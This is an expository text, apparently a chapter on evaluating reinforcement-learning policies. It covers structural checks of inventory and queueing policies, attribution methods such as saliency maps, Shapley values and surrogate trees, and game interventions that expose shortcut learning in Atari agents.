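A monotone V does not guarantee that the optimal policy has a threshold form. *Optimal Threshold Type Policies for Partially Observable Restless Bandits* (2026) points out that the threshold depends on the difference between two action values, which may not be monotone even when both values are. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lists the usual conditions: rewards and transitions must be monotone in the state, and the advantage of one action over another may change in only one direction as the state rises. The right form can also depend on details of the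 problem. *Task-oriented Age of Information for Remote Inference with Hybrid Language Models* (2025) derives four possible threshold structures for a scheduling problem, and in its example the correct one changes when a single parameter passes 11. An evaluator who borrows a theorem therefore has to check its conditions for the exact problem.

### One senseless order in an inventory policy

Consider a shop that orders one product every week and receives it at once. Let $c_u$ be the loss from being one unit short and $c_o$ the cost of having one unit left over. Raising the stock after ordering from y to y + 1 changes the expected profit by

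$$c_u \Pr(D > y) - c_o \Pr(D \le y)$$

where D is the week's demand. This gain shrinks as y grows, so the shop should keep adding units until it reaches zero, at the level S where $\Pr(D \le S) = c_u/(c_u+c_o)$. The stock on hand before ordering doesn't appear in the formula, which is why the same S applies whatever the shop already has. If $c_u$ is 9 and $c_o$ is 1, S is the level that covers demand in 90 per cent of weeks. Suppose this level is 20 and average demand is 12.

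| Stock before ordering | 5 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal order | 15 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Learned policy's order | 14 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Stock after the learned order | 19 | 21 | 20 | 30 |

The learned policy orders more when stock is 24 than when it is 18, which breaks monotonicity. A smaller fault is that its order falls by seven units when stock rises by six, from 12 to 18, whereas a base-stock policy never cuts its order by more than the rise in stock.

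The order at 24 barely changes the return. From the three lower stock levels, the policy never raises stock above 21, so stock reaches 24 only after something unusual, such as a customer sending back a large order. If this happens one week in 1,000, the six surplus units add about 6 to the total cost each time, or 0.006 a week on average. The best policy costs about 11 a week in storage and lost sales, so the fault adds roughly 0.05 per cent.

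An order of six units is less than the shop sells in an average week, so the surplus soon sells. A larger order at the same point could be ruinous. If the policy ordered 15 whenever stock was 24 or more, stock would grow by about three units a week and never come down. One customer return would be enough to start this growth, and a test that began with low stock and had no such return would never show it.

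### Amazon's learned policies against the theory

In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues at Amazon (2025) trained neural-network policies on classical inventory problems and compared the learned orders with what theory predicts. They simulated 40,000 products with different prices, costs and demand patterns, and a single policy had to serve them all. Each product had one demand history. The policy received the product's costs, current stock and last 32 demand figures, but not the distribution that generated the demand.

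Because orders don't affect demand, the training method, DirectBackprop, can use a simulator to replay the same demand history under any policy and calculate how a small change in each network weight would alter the total reward. Training runs started from random stock levels to expose the policy to a wider range of states. The tests used 100,000 new products over 500 periods.

| Problem | Reference policy | Learned policy's reward relative to it |
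|---|---|---|
| Lost sales, immediate delivery | Optimal, knowing the demand distribution | −0.41% |
| Lost sales, delivery after 2 to 7 periods | Vector base-stock heuristic | +0.29% to +3.79% |
| Perishable goods, shelf life of 2 to 7 periods | Best base-stock level for each product | −0.73% to −0.51% |
| Two suppliers, delivery after 0 and 1 periods | Optimal | −0.36% |
| Two suppliers, delivery after 2 and 4 to 9 periods | Heuristic with two base-stock levels | −0.35% to +1.68% |

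In the first problem, customers who find the shelf empty leave, and a base-stock policy is optimal. Maggiar and colleagues fixed a product and a date, varied only the stock on hand, and plotted the learned policy's order. For three random products, the result was an almost perfect line with a slope of −1. They also took the order at zero stock as the learned base-stock level and compared it with the true level, S, for 1,000 products. The two agreed well, though less so for products with volatile demand, whose distribution is harder to infer from 32 past figures.

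With a delivery delay, the state includes every order on its way, and no simple formula gives the best policy. In theory, the best order still falls as either on-hand or incoming stock rises. For a two-period delay, the researchers plotted the learned policy's order as contours over these two quantities. The policy, which had beaten both heuristics in the reward comparison, had the expected general shape but broke this rule in some regions. States from a test run clustered in one area of the plot, and the researchers attribute the violations partly to the policy's lack of experience outside it. Violations were more frequent in plots for a five-period delay, which showed combinations of stock that the policy would rarely meet.

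For goods that expire after two periods, the learned order fell by less than one unit for each extra unit in stock. Theory predicts this slope because old stock may spoil before anyone buys it, but a reviewer expecting a base-stock line would have flagged it as a fault. With a shelf life of three periods, orders for some products again rose with stock.

The policies also learned forms that involve two decisions, such as how much to order from a fast supplier and from a slow one. When customers wait for unmet orders and the suppliers' delivery times differ by one period, the optimal policy has a separate target for each supplier, and the learned orders nearly reproduced it. In the lost-sales version, the learned order from the slow supplier became almost constant as that supplier's delay grew, which agrees with a theorem about very long delays.

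When the shop can also return goods for a refund, the best policy is an interval-stock rule. The shop buys up to a lower level when stock is below it, returns goods down to an upper level when stock is above it, and does nothing in between. The learned policy appeared to follow this rule, although returning goods was useful only in the first period of each training run. The researchers had deliberately started training with stock of up to 20 times mean demand, and the policy then behaved well at high stock, which fits their explanation of the earlier faults. The evidence about the policy's form is still a visual judgement of plots for a few products, so it does not show how often violations occur.

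### Building the known form into training

Maggiar and colleagues' remedy, the Structure-Informed Policy Network, penalises violations during training. For lost sales with a delay of L periods, let $y^0$ be the stock on hand and $y^k$ the stock due in k periods. The optimal order $q^*$ satisfies

$$-1 \le \frac{\partial q^*}{\partial y^{L-1}} \le \dots \le \frac{\partial q^*}{\partial y^{0}} \le 0$$

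The order falls with every kind of stock, by at most one unit per unit, and responds most strongly to the most recent orders. The method rewrites each inequality as a function g that is positive when the policy violates it, and replaces the reward $R_t$ with

$$R_t - \lambda \sum_g \max(0, g)^2$$

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the shop example, the order rises by 4 between stocks of 18 and 24, an average slope of 0.67, and the squared violation is 0.44. The drop that was too steep exceeds its limit by only 0.17, which gives 0.03. Training computes the slopes with the same automatic differentiation that it already uses to update the network.

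Some networks are monotone by design, but the researchers note that these are either less flexible or hard to train, and that monotonicity alone doesn't impose the limits on how strongly the order may respond. The penalty is easier to add but offers no guarantee, because it applies only at states the policy visits in training. On the original simulated products, the penalty changed the average reward by between −0.26 and +0.07 per cent, and the plotted contours came closer to what theory requires.

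A harder test used sales records from Corporación Favorita, an Ecuadorian grocery chain. The training data covered 26 weeks of 2013 that did not include Christmas. The test data covered 162 weeks from January 2014, including the surge in demand after the earthquake of April 2016. The researchers drew 200 training sets of each size and trained two policies on each set, one with the penalty and one without. The table gives the median reward in the test.

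| Products in the training set | Without penalty | With penalty | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,119.28 | 2,133.85 | 0.69% |
| 500 | 2,180.35 | 2,183.64 | 0.15% |
| 1,000 | 2,198.36 | 2,199.62 | 0.06% |
| 5,000 | 2,229.50 | 2,229.74 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2,240.17 | 2,240.19 | 0.00% |

The penalty improved the typical policy only a little, and not at all once the policy had enough data. It helped mainly in the worst cases. Some policies trained without it failed catastrophically, especially those with little training data. After the earthquake, one unpenalised policy trained on 1,000 products began buying more and more as its stock grew. For one product, its orders nearly matched those of the penalised version over the usual range of 0 to 300 units, but beyond that range it kept buying despite a huge surplus. This is the same kind of error as the order at 24, except that an earthquake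 triggered it instead of a customer return, and the policy's own purchases kept making it worse.

Alibaba builds the form into the policy's output instead. In *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026), the network outputs a target level μ, and the order is max(μ − total stock, 0), where total stock includes shipments on their way. By October 2025 the company was using this method to restock every product on its Tmall shopping platform, covering over a million product-warehouse combinations. The form also made training easier. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), one standard algorithm needed 32 trial configurations without the base-stock form, and seven with it, to outperform training through a differentiable simulator, the approach Amazon uses.

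This doesn't ensure a base-stock policy, because the network also takes the stock as an input and can change its target accordingly. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the network can learn to undo the form. The faulty shop policy would fit their formula with targets of 19, 21, 20 and 30. But the formula lets an evaluator plot the target against stock. The target should stay flat, so the jump to 30 would be obvious.

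Some designs guarantee that the learned policy has the optimal form. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) describes a policy that accepts or rejects requests according to their value. In its linear version, the preference for accepting is a weighted sum in which the weight on value can't be negative, so a higher value never turns acceptance into rejection. The threshold can be calculated from the weights. If the preference is 2u − 0.5, where u is the value divided by its maximum of 24, the policy accepts when u is at least 0.25, which is a value of 6.

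Roy and colleagues go further and learn only the threshold. For a queue with at most 20 customers, this leaves 21 candidates out of about a million possible policies. The restriction rules out senseless exceptions to the threshold rule, but it also makes a later check of the policy's form uninformative, because the policy will pass even if training did nothing to find the right threshold.

### Comparing costs with a computed optimum

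A policy can have the right form and still be badly wrong. In the shop, a policy that always ordered up to 40 would satisfy every condition on the slope while holding twice the stock it should. Maggiar and colleagues found that training on as few as three products was enough to produce what looked like a base-stock policy, but not a very good one. To check the order-up-to levels, an evaluator needs the optimal policy itself, or at least its cost.

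Alvo, Russo and Kanoria (2023), in *Neural Inventory Control in Networks via Hindsight Differentiable Policy Optimization*, tested learned policies on problems where decades of research make comparison with the optimum possible. For a single store whose customers wait for out-of-stock goods, they could calculate the optimal cost exactly, and the learned policies cost on average 0.03 per cent more across 24 cases. For a warehouse that passes goods straight on to as many as ten stores, they had only a lower bound, a cost that no policy can beat. The learned policies cost on average 0.15 per cent more than this bound, and 0.47 per cent more in the worst of 24 cases, so they were at most that far above the true optimum. For problems with several locations, they report the best of three training runs because occasional runs did worse, so the warehouse figures show what the method can achieve rather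 than what a single run will deliver.

For a single store with lost sales, the published optimal costs are given to only two decimals. Alvo and colleagues therefore treat gaps below 0.25 per cent as undetectable, and their policies stayed within that limit in all 192 runs. In six of the same cases, earlier work with a generic algorithm had left gaps of 3.0 to 6.7 per cent, even after trying about 250 configurations for each. Comparison with the optimal cost can therefore expose a poor policy that would look good beside other learned ones. But average cost, like the return, can hide faults. The shop's fault at 24 adds only 0.05 per cent, so this comparison would miss it.

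In *Empirical Evaluation of Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Service Control*, Walton and Nicolosi (2026) trained policies to choose among five service speeds for a single-server queue, balancing waiting against energy use. In theory, the best speed never falls as the queue grows, and they computed the optimal thresholds. All three of their algorithms came close to the optimal reward. They compared rewards and queue lengths but did not check whether the learned speeds rise with the queue, which a plot of speed against queue length for each policy would have shown.

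Recent work on maintenance offers theorems and strong reference policies more often than checks of learned policies. *Threshold Structure of Optimal Policies in Restart POMDPs* (2026) studies problems where a controller can reset a process but can't always observe its condition, as when a technician replaces a part that may be worn. It proves that the best policy resets the process once enough time has passed since its state was last known, and that the wait is never longer when that state was worse. *Risk or Replace* (2026) uses an oracle that knows how each component wears as its reference, and bases maintenance decisions on estimates of what the oracle would do. On real degradation data, this approach cost 0.63 per cent less than a leading existing policy.

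### When a deviation is not a mistake

A policy may depart from the expected form because the theorem's assumptions don't hold. The shop's base-stock rule assumes that there is no fixed charge for ordering. If there is a large one for every delivery, it is better to let stock run down and then order a lot at once, as in the classic (s, S) policies that Alvo and colleagues mention. Orders of 15, 0, 0 and 0 at the four stock levels could then be optimal, although they violate the limit on the slope.

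Ordering more when stock is higher can even be right. Suppose staff build up stock by hand before promotions, and the policy's inputs don't include promotions. High stock then predicts high demand, so ordering six units at a stock of 24 may be sensible as long as staff keep doing this. An evaluator who finds a violation should therefore compare the policy's action with the one based on theory by starting runs from that state in a simulator that includes the features the theorem leaves out.

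*Planning or Learning* (Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat, 2026) compared learned maintenance policies with a planner that forbids failures. One crew looked after six bearings for 8,000 steps. Each service cost 25, and the penalty for a failure ranged from 100 to 10,000. The learned policies let some bearings fail even when the penalty was high. Lee and colleagues attributed this to discounting, which biases a policy against maintenance when a bearing lasts longer than the period over which future costs still carry weight.

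At most of the penalties, however, failures are cheap under the study's own cost formula. A working bearing costs 1 per step to run, and a failed one costs nothing. Even the longest-lived bearing fails by step 2,803 without maintenance, so leaving it broken saves 5,197 in running costs, more than a penalty of 5,000. Keeping every bearing in service is clearly cheaper over the whole run only when the penalty is 10,000. At lower penalties, a policy that lets bearings fail may be correctly minimizing the cost it was given, so the cost formula needs to be checked before the policy.

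Most practical problems have no theorem of this kind. Alvo and colleagues call comparison with a true optimum "quite rare" in deep reinforcement learning, and Maggiar and colleagues write that fully known optimal policies mostly belong to highly simplified models. Without a theorem, an evaluator can still ask experts for individual relations that any sensible policy should satisfy and check them automatically, as in metamorphic testing. For example, if the forecast rises and nothing else changes, the policy should not order less.

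## Estimating which inputs drive the decisions

A policy can match the theory in every state it meets and still rely on the wrong inputs, like the robot arm that bins batteries because their wrappers are orange. Attribution methods estimate how much each input contributed to a choice of action, with the aim of detecting such reliance before the wrappers change. Most of them alter or remove an input and measure how the policy's output changes, and the resulting estimate depends heavily on what replaces that input.

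### Saliency maps

For a policy that takes images as input, evaluators usually display attributions as a saliency map, a heat map laid over the image. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) describes four kinds of method for producing these maps. Gradient methods compute how strongly the network's output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Perturbation methods alter a patch of the image, and object methods mask a whole object, such as a ball. The fourth kind uses networks with built-in attention units, whose weights an evaluator can plot.

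In perturbation saliency, the evaluator blurs a small patch of the image I, feeds the altered image I′ to the network, and compares the scores z that the network gives to the actions. A common measure is

$$S = \tfrac12\,\lVert z(I) - z(I')\rVert^2$$

Suppose the sorting arm's network scores "bin" at 2.0 and "shred" at 0.5, and blurring a patch of the wrapper changes these scores to 1.0 and 0.9. The patch's saliency is half the sum of the squared changes, ½(1.0² + 0.4²) = 0.58. Repeating this for every patch produces the saliency map. The arm still bins the item after the blur, because "bin" still has the higher score, so a patch can be bright on the map even when blurring it doesn't change the action.

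A dark patch can mislead too. Blurring removes detail but leaves the average colour, so an arm that bins anything orange might show saliency only along the edges of the wrapper. Painting the patch grey would work better here, but altering one patch at a time can still miss redundant cues. If a battery has two orange labels and the arm bins anything with at least one, covering either label alone changes nothing, so both get a saliency of zero even though the arm's decision depends only on them.

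### Shapley values

Shapley values avoid this problem by removing the inputs in every possible combination. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, apply them to policies by treating the inputs as the players. The value of input i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

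where N is the set of all n inputs and v(C) is the policy's output when only the inputs in C are available. The bracket is the change that input i makes when it joins C. The fraction sets the weights so that $\phi_i$ is the average change over all orders in which the inputs could arrive.

Two inputs have only two possible orders. Suppose the arm's probability of binning an item is 0.1 with no information, 0.6 with the colour alone, 0.3 with the weight alone, and 0.9 with both.

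$$\phi_{\text{colour}} = \tfrac12(0.6-0.1) + \tfrac12(0.9-0.3) = 0.55$$

$$\phi_{\text{weight}} = \tfrac12(0.3-0.1) + \tfrac12(0.9-0.6) = 0.25$$

The two values add up to 0.8, the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Each of the two orange labels gets ½ instead of zero. An exact calculation has to cover every subset of the inputs, and 16 inputs have 65,536 subsets, so practical versions usually estimate the values from a sample.

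A network can't produce an output with an input missing, so the evaluator has to substitute something for it. The substitute can be a fixed baseline, such as zero. Qian and colleagues instead average the policy's output over the states the policy visits in which the available inputs have the same values. They call this on-manifold, and prefer it because arbitrary values can create inputs unlike anything in training.

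### Two sensors that always agree

Suppose the arm has two sensors that each report 1 for a battery and 0 for scrap, and that always agreed in training. One policy follows sensor 1 and another follows sensor 2. A third and a fourth average the readings. The third bins the item if the average is at least 0.5, and the fourth only if it is above 0.5. When the sensors agree, all four policies bin every battery and shred all scrap. The table gives each policy's Shapley values for a battery and what it does with the battery when a sensor fails and reports 0.

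| Policy | Values for sensors 1 and 2, baseline of 0 | Values, on-manifold | Sensor 1 fails | Sensor 2 fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows sensor 1 | 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ | Shreds | Bins |
| Follows sensor 2 | 0 and 1 | ½ and ½ | Bins | Shreds |
| Average at least 0.5 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | Bins | Bins |
| Average above 0.5 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | Shreds | Shreds |

The on-manifold values are the same for all four policies. In the visited states, a reading of 1 from one sensor implies a reading of 1 from the other, so either sensor alone brings the output to 1. With no readings, the output is the share of batteries, 0.0001, so each sensor's value is just under ½. On-manifold values depend only on what a policy does in the states it visits, so they cannot distinguish policies that act identically there.

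The baseline values do separate the first three policies, because they test the network on readings that disagree. Such readings never occurred in training, but a broken sensor would produce them. The two averaging policies still get equal values, even though only the third policy works correctly when either sensor breaks and reports 0. If the broken sensor reported 1 instead, the fourth policy would work correctly and the third would bin all the scrap. An evaluator who wants to know which failures the arm tolerates has to simulate them.

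### A hundred taxi policies

The sensor example is small enough to check by hand. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) looks for the same effect in trained networks. (The Racetrack glyphs came from a different group with a similar name.) In the Rashomon effect, which Leo Breiman described in 2001, models trained on the same data predict equally well but rely on different inputs. Researchers had studied it mainly in classification, where two models' answers are easy to compare. Policies are harder to compare because chance affects every episode, and a sample of runs gives only an estimate.

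Gross and colleagues used a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. A model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities from a formal description of the task, first found an optimal policy. They then trained 100 networks to imitate it, changing only the random seed. To compare the networks, they built a complete map of the states each policy could reach and with what probability. They started from the initial state, looked up the policy's action, added every state that could follow, and repeated this until no new states appeared. For 82 of the 100 policies these maps were identical, and all 82 completed the five jobs with certainty.

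The researchers then ranked the ten inputs of each policy by gradient saliency, averaged over the training data. The 21 policies they list have nine different rankings. For example, some rank fuel second and the taxi's horizontal position third, while others reverse the two. The disagreement is milder than in the sensor example, since the same five inputs rank highest in every listed policy. Some of the disagreement may come from states that no policy reaches, because the training data covered all states of the task while the check for identical behaviour covered only the reachable ones.

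The input "done", which apparently marks the end of an episode, comes first in every listed ranking. It presumably has the same value throughout a run, and if so, it can't explain why the taxi turns north in one state and east in another. A gradient shows how the output would respond if an input changed, even for an input that never does.

Gross and colleagues tested whether the hidden differences matter by requiring five of the matching policies to complete more than five jobs. The table gives the probability of completing them all.

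| Policy | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of the five | 0.875 | 0.423 | 0.046 | 0.0 |
| Majority vote | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Best choice among the five policies' actions | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

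Policies that were indistinguishable at five jobs ranged from certain failure to certain success at seven. An ensemble that takes the majority's action did better than a random pick at six and seven jobs, but no better than policy 2, and it failed completely at eight. In the last row, the model checker picks the best action in each state from those that at least one of the five policies would take. It uses a full description of the task to do this, so the row does not represent a policy that could simply be deployed. The result shows that the five policies' choices always included a good action, but not that the ensemble could identify it. The practical benefit is in verification, because restricting the task to these actions reduces it from 72,064 states to 6,209.

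The study did not test whether the rankings could have predicted which policies would fail, and Gross and colleagues leave the link between attributions and particular shifts to future work. An evaluator with five matching policies and their rankings would still not know which one to deploy, but could find out by running all five on six or seven jobs.

### Surrogate policies and fidelity

An attribution gives the importance of an input but not the rule that uses it. To get a rule, an evaluator can fit a surrogate policy, as with the policy graphs for Cart Pole. Common choices are a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, and a regression, which computes a weighted sum. The usual measure of how well the surrogate π̂ imitates the policy π is fidelity, the share of states in which both choose the same action:

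$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S} \mathbf{1}\{\hat\pi(s)=\pi(s)\}$$

The set S normally consists of states recorded while the policy was running, so fidelity, like return, gives little weight to rare states and none to states that were never recorded. If the arm bins every battery and one item in 10,000 is a battery, the surrogate "shred everything" has a fidelity of 99.99 per cent but omits the only decision that matters. If two sensors always agree in the recordings, a tree that uses sensor 1 perfectly imitates a policy that uses sensor 2. An evaluator who trusted the tree would wrongly expect a failure of sensor 2 to be harmless. A tree is also small enough for formal verification, but a proof about the tree applies to the deployed policy only if the tree replaces the original network.

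SILVER, a method by Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), uses Shapley values to choose the states for fitting the surrogate, but it was limited to tasks with two actions. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended it to two Atari games, MsPacman with nine actions and RoadRunner with 18. They trained policies with three standard algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C), recorded 1,000 episodes of each, and compressed every image to 16 numerical features. They computed the Shapley values of these features for each state, then grouped the states by these values into as many clusters as there are actions. For every pair of clusters, they picked the recorded state whose Shapley values were closest to equidistant from the two cluster centres. They then ran the policy on these boundary states to get its actions, which is the "RL-guided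 labelling" of the title, and fitted trees and regressions to the resulting state-action pairs. The original method inferred the action from the nearest clusters, which becomes ambiguous when there are more than two clusters.

Taking one state per pair of clusters gives only 36 states for MsPacman and 153 for RoadRunner from a thousand episodes. Each cluster may not correspond to one action, so a state equally far from two clusters may not be one where the policy rates two actions about equally. Fidelity was a poor guide to performance. In MsPacman, a logistic regression agreed with the PPO policy in 82.9 per cent of states but scored badly. In RoadRunner, a tree agreed with the DQN policy in only 54.7 per cent of states but scored higher than the policy.

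ReShap (Qian et al.) drops the boundary states, fits the surrogates to every state the policy visited, and uses the Shapley values only for explanation. The table shows each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original policy's.

| Task and algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
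| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

The table leaves out the A2C policies for the two Atari games because they took the same action at every recorded step (173,506 steps in MsPacman), so any surrogate imitates them perfectly. Linear regression does badly because it treats the action's number as a quantity. In LunarLander, 0 means "do nothing", 1 "fire the left engine" and 2 "fire the main engine", so linear regression predicts "fire the left engine" for a state halfway between doing nothing and firing the main engine.

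The DQN policy for LunarLander shows most clearly that a surrogate with higher fidelity can earn a lower return. The tree agreed with the policy in 78.0 per cent of states but earned less than half its return, while the logistic regression agreed in 73.0 per cent and earned almost twice as much. One wrong action can take the craft into states that the original policy never visited, for which the surrogate had no training examples. A surrogate that does much better than the policy is no better as an explanation, since it evidently leaves out some of the policy's mistakes. Qian and colleagues treat return as the main measure and fidelity as secondary, which makes sense for choosing a replacement policy but not for finding faults in the original.

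Both studies also tested the MsPacman tree on people. SILVER used 30 participants with training in reinforcement learning, and ReShap used 50 participants. Participants received the tree and the feature values of four game states, worked out which action the tree would choose, and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. Qian and colleagues conclude that ReShap's policies remain comprehensible and trustworthy to people. But answers counted as correct if they matched the tree, not the original network, so participants could score just as well with a tree that misrepresented the policy. The 16 features have no names or meanings, so a participant can follow "feature 12 is at most 14,173" without learning anything about how the policy plays.

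The ReShap questions seem to belong to the earlier study. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, which fit the thresholds in the SILVER tree. ReShap's own tree starts with feature 13, and the questions give no value for it.

### Saliency maps as evidence

Atrey and colleagues raised the best-known objection to saliency maps for policies, which is that people use them to support explanations they rarely test. In a survey of 90 papers, they found 11 that relied on saliency maps to make claims about policies, with 46 such claims in total. Forty of the claims tried to explain the policy's behaviour, rather than just describe where it was "looking". Only three came with any further experimental evidence. Some were almost impossible to test, such as the claim that a policy noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

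In Breakout, a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and good policies often open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can destroy bricks from behind. Saliency maps show a bright area at the tunnel, and a popular interpretation is that the policy has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by mirroring the bricks, and then the bricks, ball and paddle together. If the interpretation were right, the tunnel should have been just as bright on the other side of the wall, but the bright area did not move with it.

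This result weakens the story more than it weakens the map. A policy that usually opened its tunnel on one side need not treat both sides alike, and the map may correctly reflect this. The researchers criticise the method itself because blurring a patch produces an image that the game could never show, and the network's output for such an image may mean little. They recommend changing the state of the game instead, and stating each claim so that an experiment can refute it, in the form "these objects are salient, so the policy has learned this representation, which results in this behaviour". They see the role of saliency maps as suggesting hypotheses.

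On-manifold Shapley values answer the complaint about unnatural images, but at the price shown by the two sensors: they can't separate policies that differ only outside the visited states. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reply to the wider objection by turning the maps into numbers and testing what they suggest. They label the pixels of each object and compute its share of the policy's "attention", by which they mean saliency:

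$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{k} R_k(x)\,R_o^{(k)}(x)$$

Here X is a fixed set of 50 images, $R_k(x)$ is the contribution of unit k in the network's last hidden layer to the output, and $R_o^{(k)}(x)$ is the contribution of object o's pixels to that unit. The sum covers the units that together account for at least 90 per cent of the output. Repeating the calculation during training gives an attention trajectory. Because the images stay the same, any change in the trajectory must come from the network, not from an object's size or sharp edges. The researchers also repeated their main results with other saliency methods.

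Beylier and colleagues trained ten Breakout policies with each of four algorithms. All the policies first shifted attention to the ball and paddle, before their scores had noticeably improved. By the end of training, DQN and its variant QR-DQN placed about 60 per cent of their attention on the bricks, while A2C and PPO placed about 20 per cent there. This difference was not visible in the scores, since QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached about 400. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN policies lost reward, in some cases nearly all of it, while the A2C and PPO policies lost almost none. Recolouring the score display and the wall above, which together cover a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the policies.

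This is much stronger evidence than a single heat map, but most of that evidence comes from the recolouring, which would have exposed the weakness without any saliency map. The attention profile was useful for choosing the bricks as the thing to change. It is hard to judge from two colour changes in one game how often such a profile would lead to the wrong object. The method also needs someone to define the objects in advance, and Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss relations between them, such as distance or speed.

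Their last experiment is a realistic version of the two sensors. A simulated arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a screen. The buttons never moved, so the policy could find them from its joint angles alone, and it attended more to these body signals than to vision. Policies trained with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres attended significantly more to the buttons. Beylier and colleagues take this as evidence that the first policies had overfitted to a redundant input. But the policies with moving buttons were trained separately and performed far worse, averaging −4.5 against 76.4. A direct test would move the buttons for the policies trained with fixed ones and count how often those policies miss.

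## Changing the task to expose wrong reasons for right actions

In an intervention, the evaluator changes one part of the task to break the link between a suspected cue and the right action, then watches what the unchanged policy does. For example, the evaluator could move the buttons for a robot arm that was trained with them in fixed positions.

### Breaking the link

If the sorting arm learned from orange-wrapped batteries and grey scrap, a tester can put grey batteries or orange scrap on the belt. Shredding a grey battery shows that the arm needs more than a battery's shape to bin an item, while binning orange scrap shows that the colour alone is enough. Both tests are worth running, because an arm that bins only orange, battery-shaped items fails the first and passes the second.

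Researchers call the learning of such cues shortcut learning. They also call it goal misgeneralisation when a policy competently pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training. The standard example comes from Langosco and colleagues (2022), who studied CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The coin was always at the end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the trained policy still ran to the end.

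CoinRun generates its levels automatically, with varied layouts and backgrounds. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) point out in *HackAtari* that this variety did not prevent the error. The coin was always at the end of the level, one of the few things that never varied, so a high return on new levels would have looked like proof that the policy had learned to find coins.

### Why an easier task tells more than a harder one

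If the arm misses more batteries when the scrap yard doubles the speed of the belt, perhaps no policy could have caught them all. But lack of time can't explain why the arm misses more when the yard halves the speed.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) base their tests on this reasoning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Earlier researchers had tested trained policies on harder versions of Atari games and seen the scores fall, but the policies could have learned the wrong thing or just faced a harder task. Blüml and colleagues instead look for simplifications, which they define as changes that keep people's scores level or raise them.

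Making a task easier rules out difficulty as the reason for a failure, but the policy may still fail because the situation is unfamiliar. An arm that times its grip to the usual belt speed may miss on a slow belt because it has never encountered one, even if it recognises every battery. Telling this kind of failure apart from one caused by a shortcut requires a closer look at what changed.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

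In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the score is the points won minus the points lost, from −21 to 21. Learned policies play it very well, but Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that many of them need little information about the ball.

The researchers made the discovery by reading the policy of their SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents). These agents list the objects on the screen with their positions, compute relations such as distances and speeds, and then choose an action with a decision tree. The tree approximates a small neural network that the researchers first trained on the relations. In Pong, the tree based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. This works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a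 slight delay, so the heights of that paddle and the ball have a correlation above 0.99. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable signal.

Ordinary policies that see only pixels had the same weakness, but their importance maps (saliency maps) did not reveal it. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a sensible player. They correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important, but they would look the same whether the player watched it to aim past the opponent or to work out where the ball was.

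To find out which, Delfosse and colleagues changed the game in two ways. In one version, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. In the other, it returns the ball and then stands still until the learned policy hits the ball back. With the opponent invisible, both the pixel policies and the SCoBots dropped to the level of random play.

The source code of Atari games is not public, so HackAtari, a collection of altered games introduced in the 2024 paper of the same name, freezes Pong's opponent by overwriting the console's memory while the game runs. Pong stores the opponent's height in memory cells 21 and 50. HackAtari changes cell 21, because the game overwrites any change to cell 50 at the next step. At every step, HackAtari compares the ball's position with its previous one. If the ball is moving toward the learned policy's side, HackAtari writes back the height the opponent had when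 it hit the ball.

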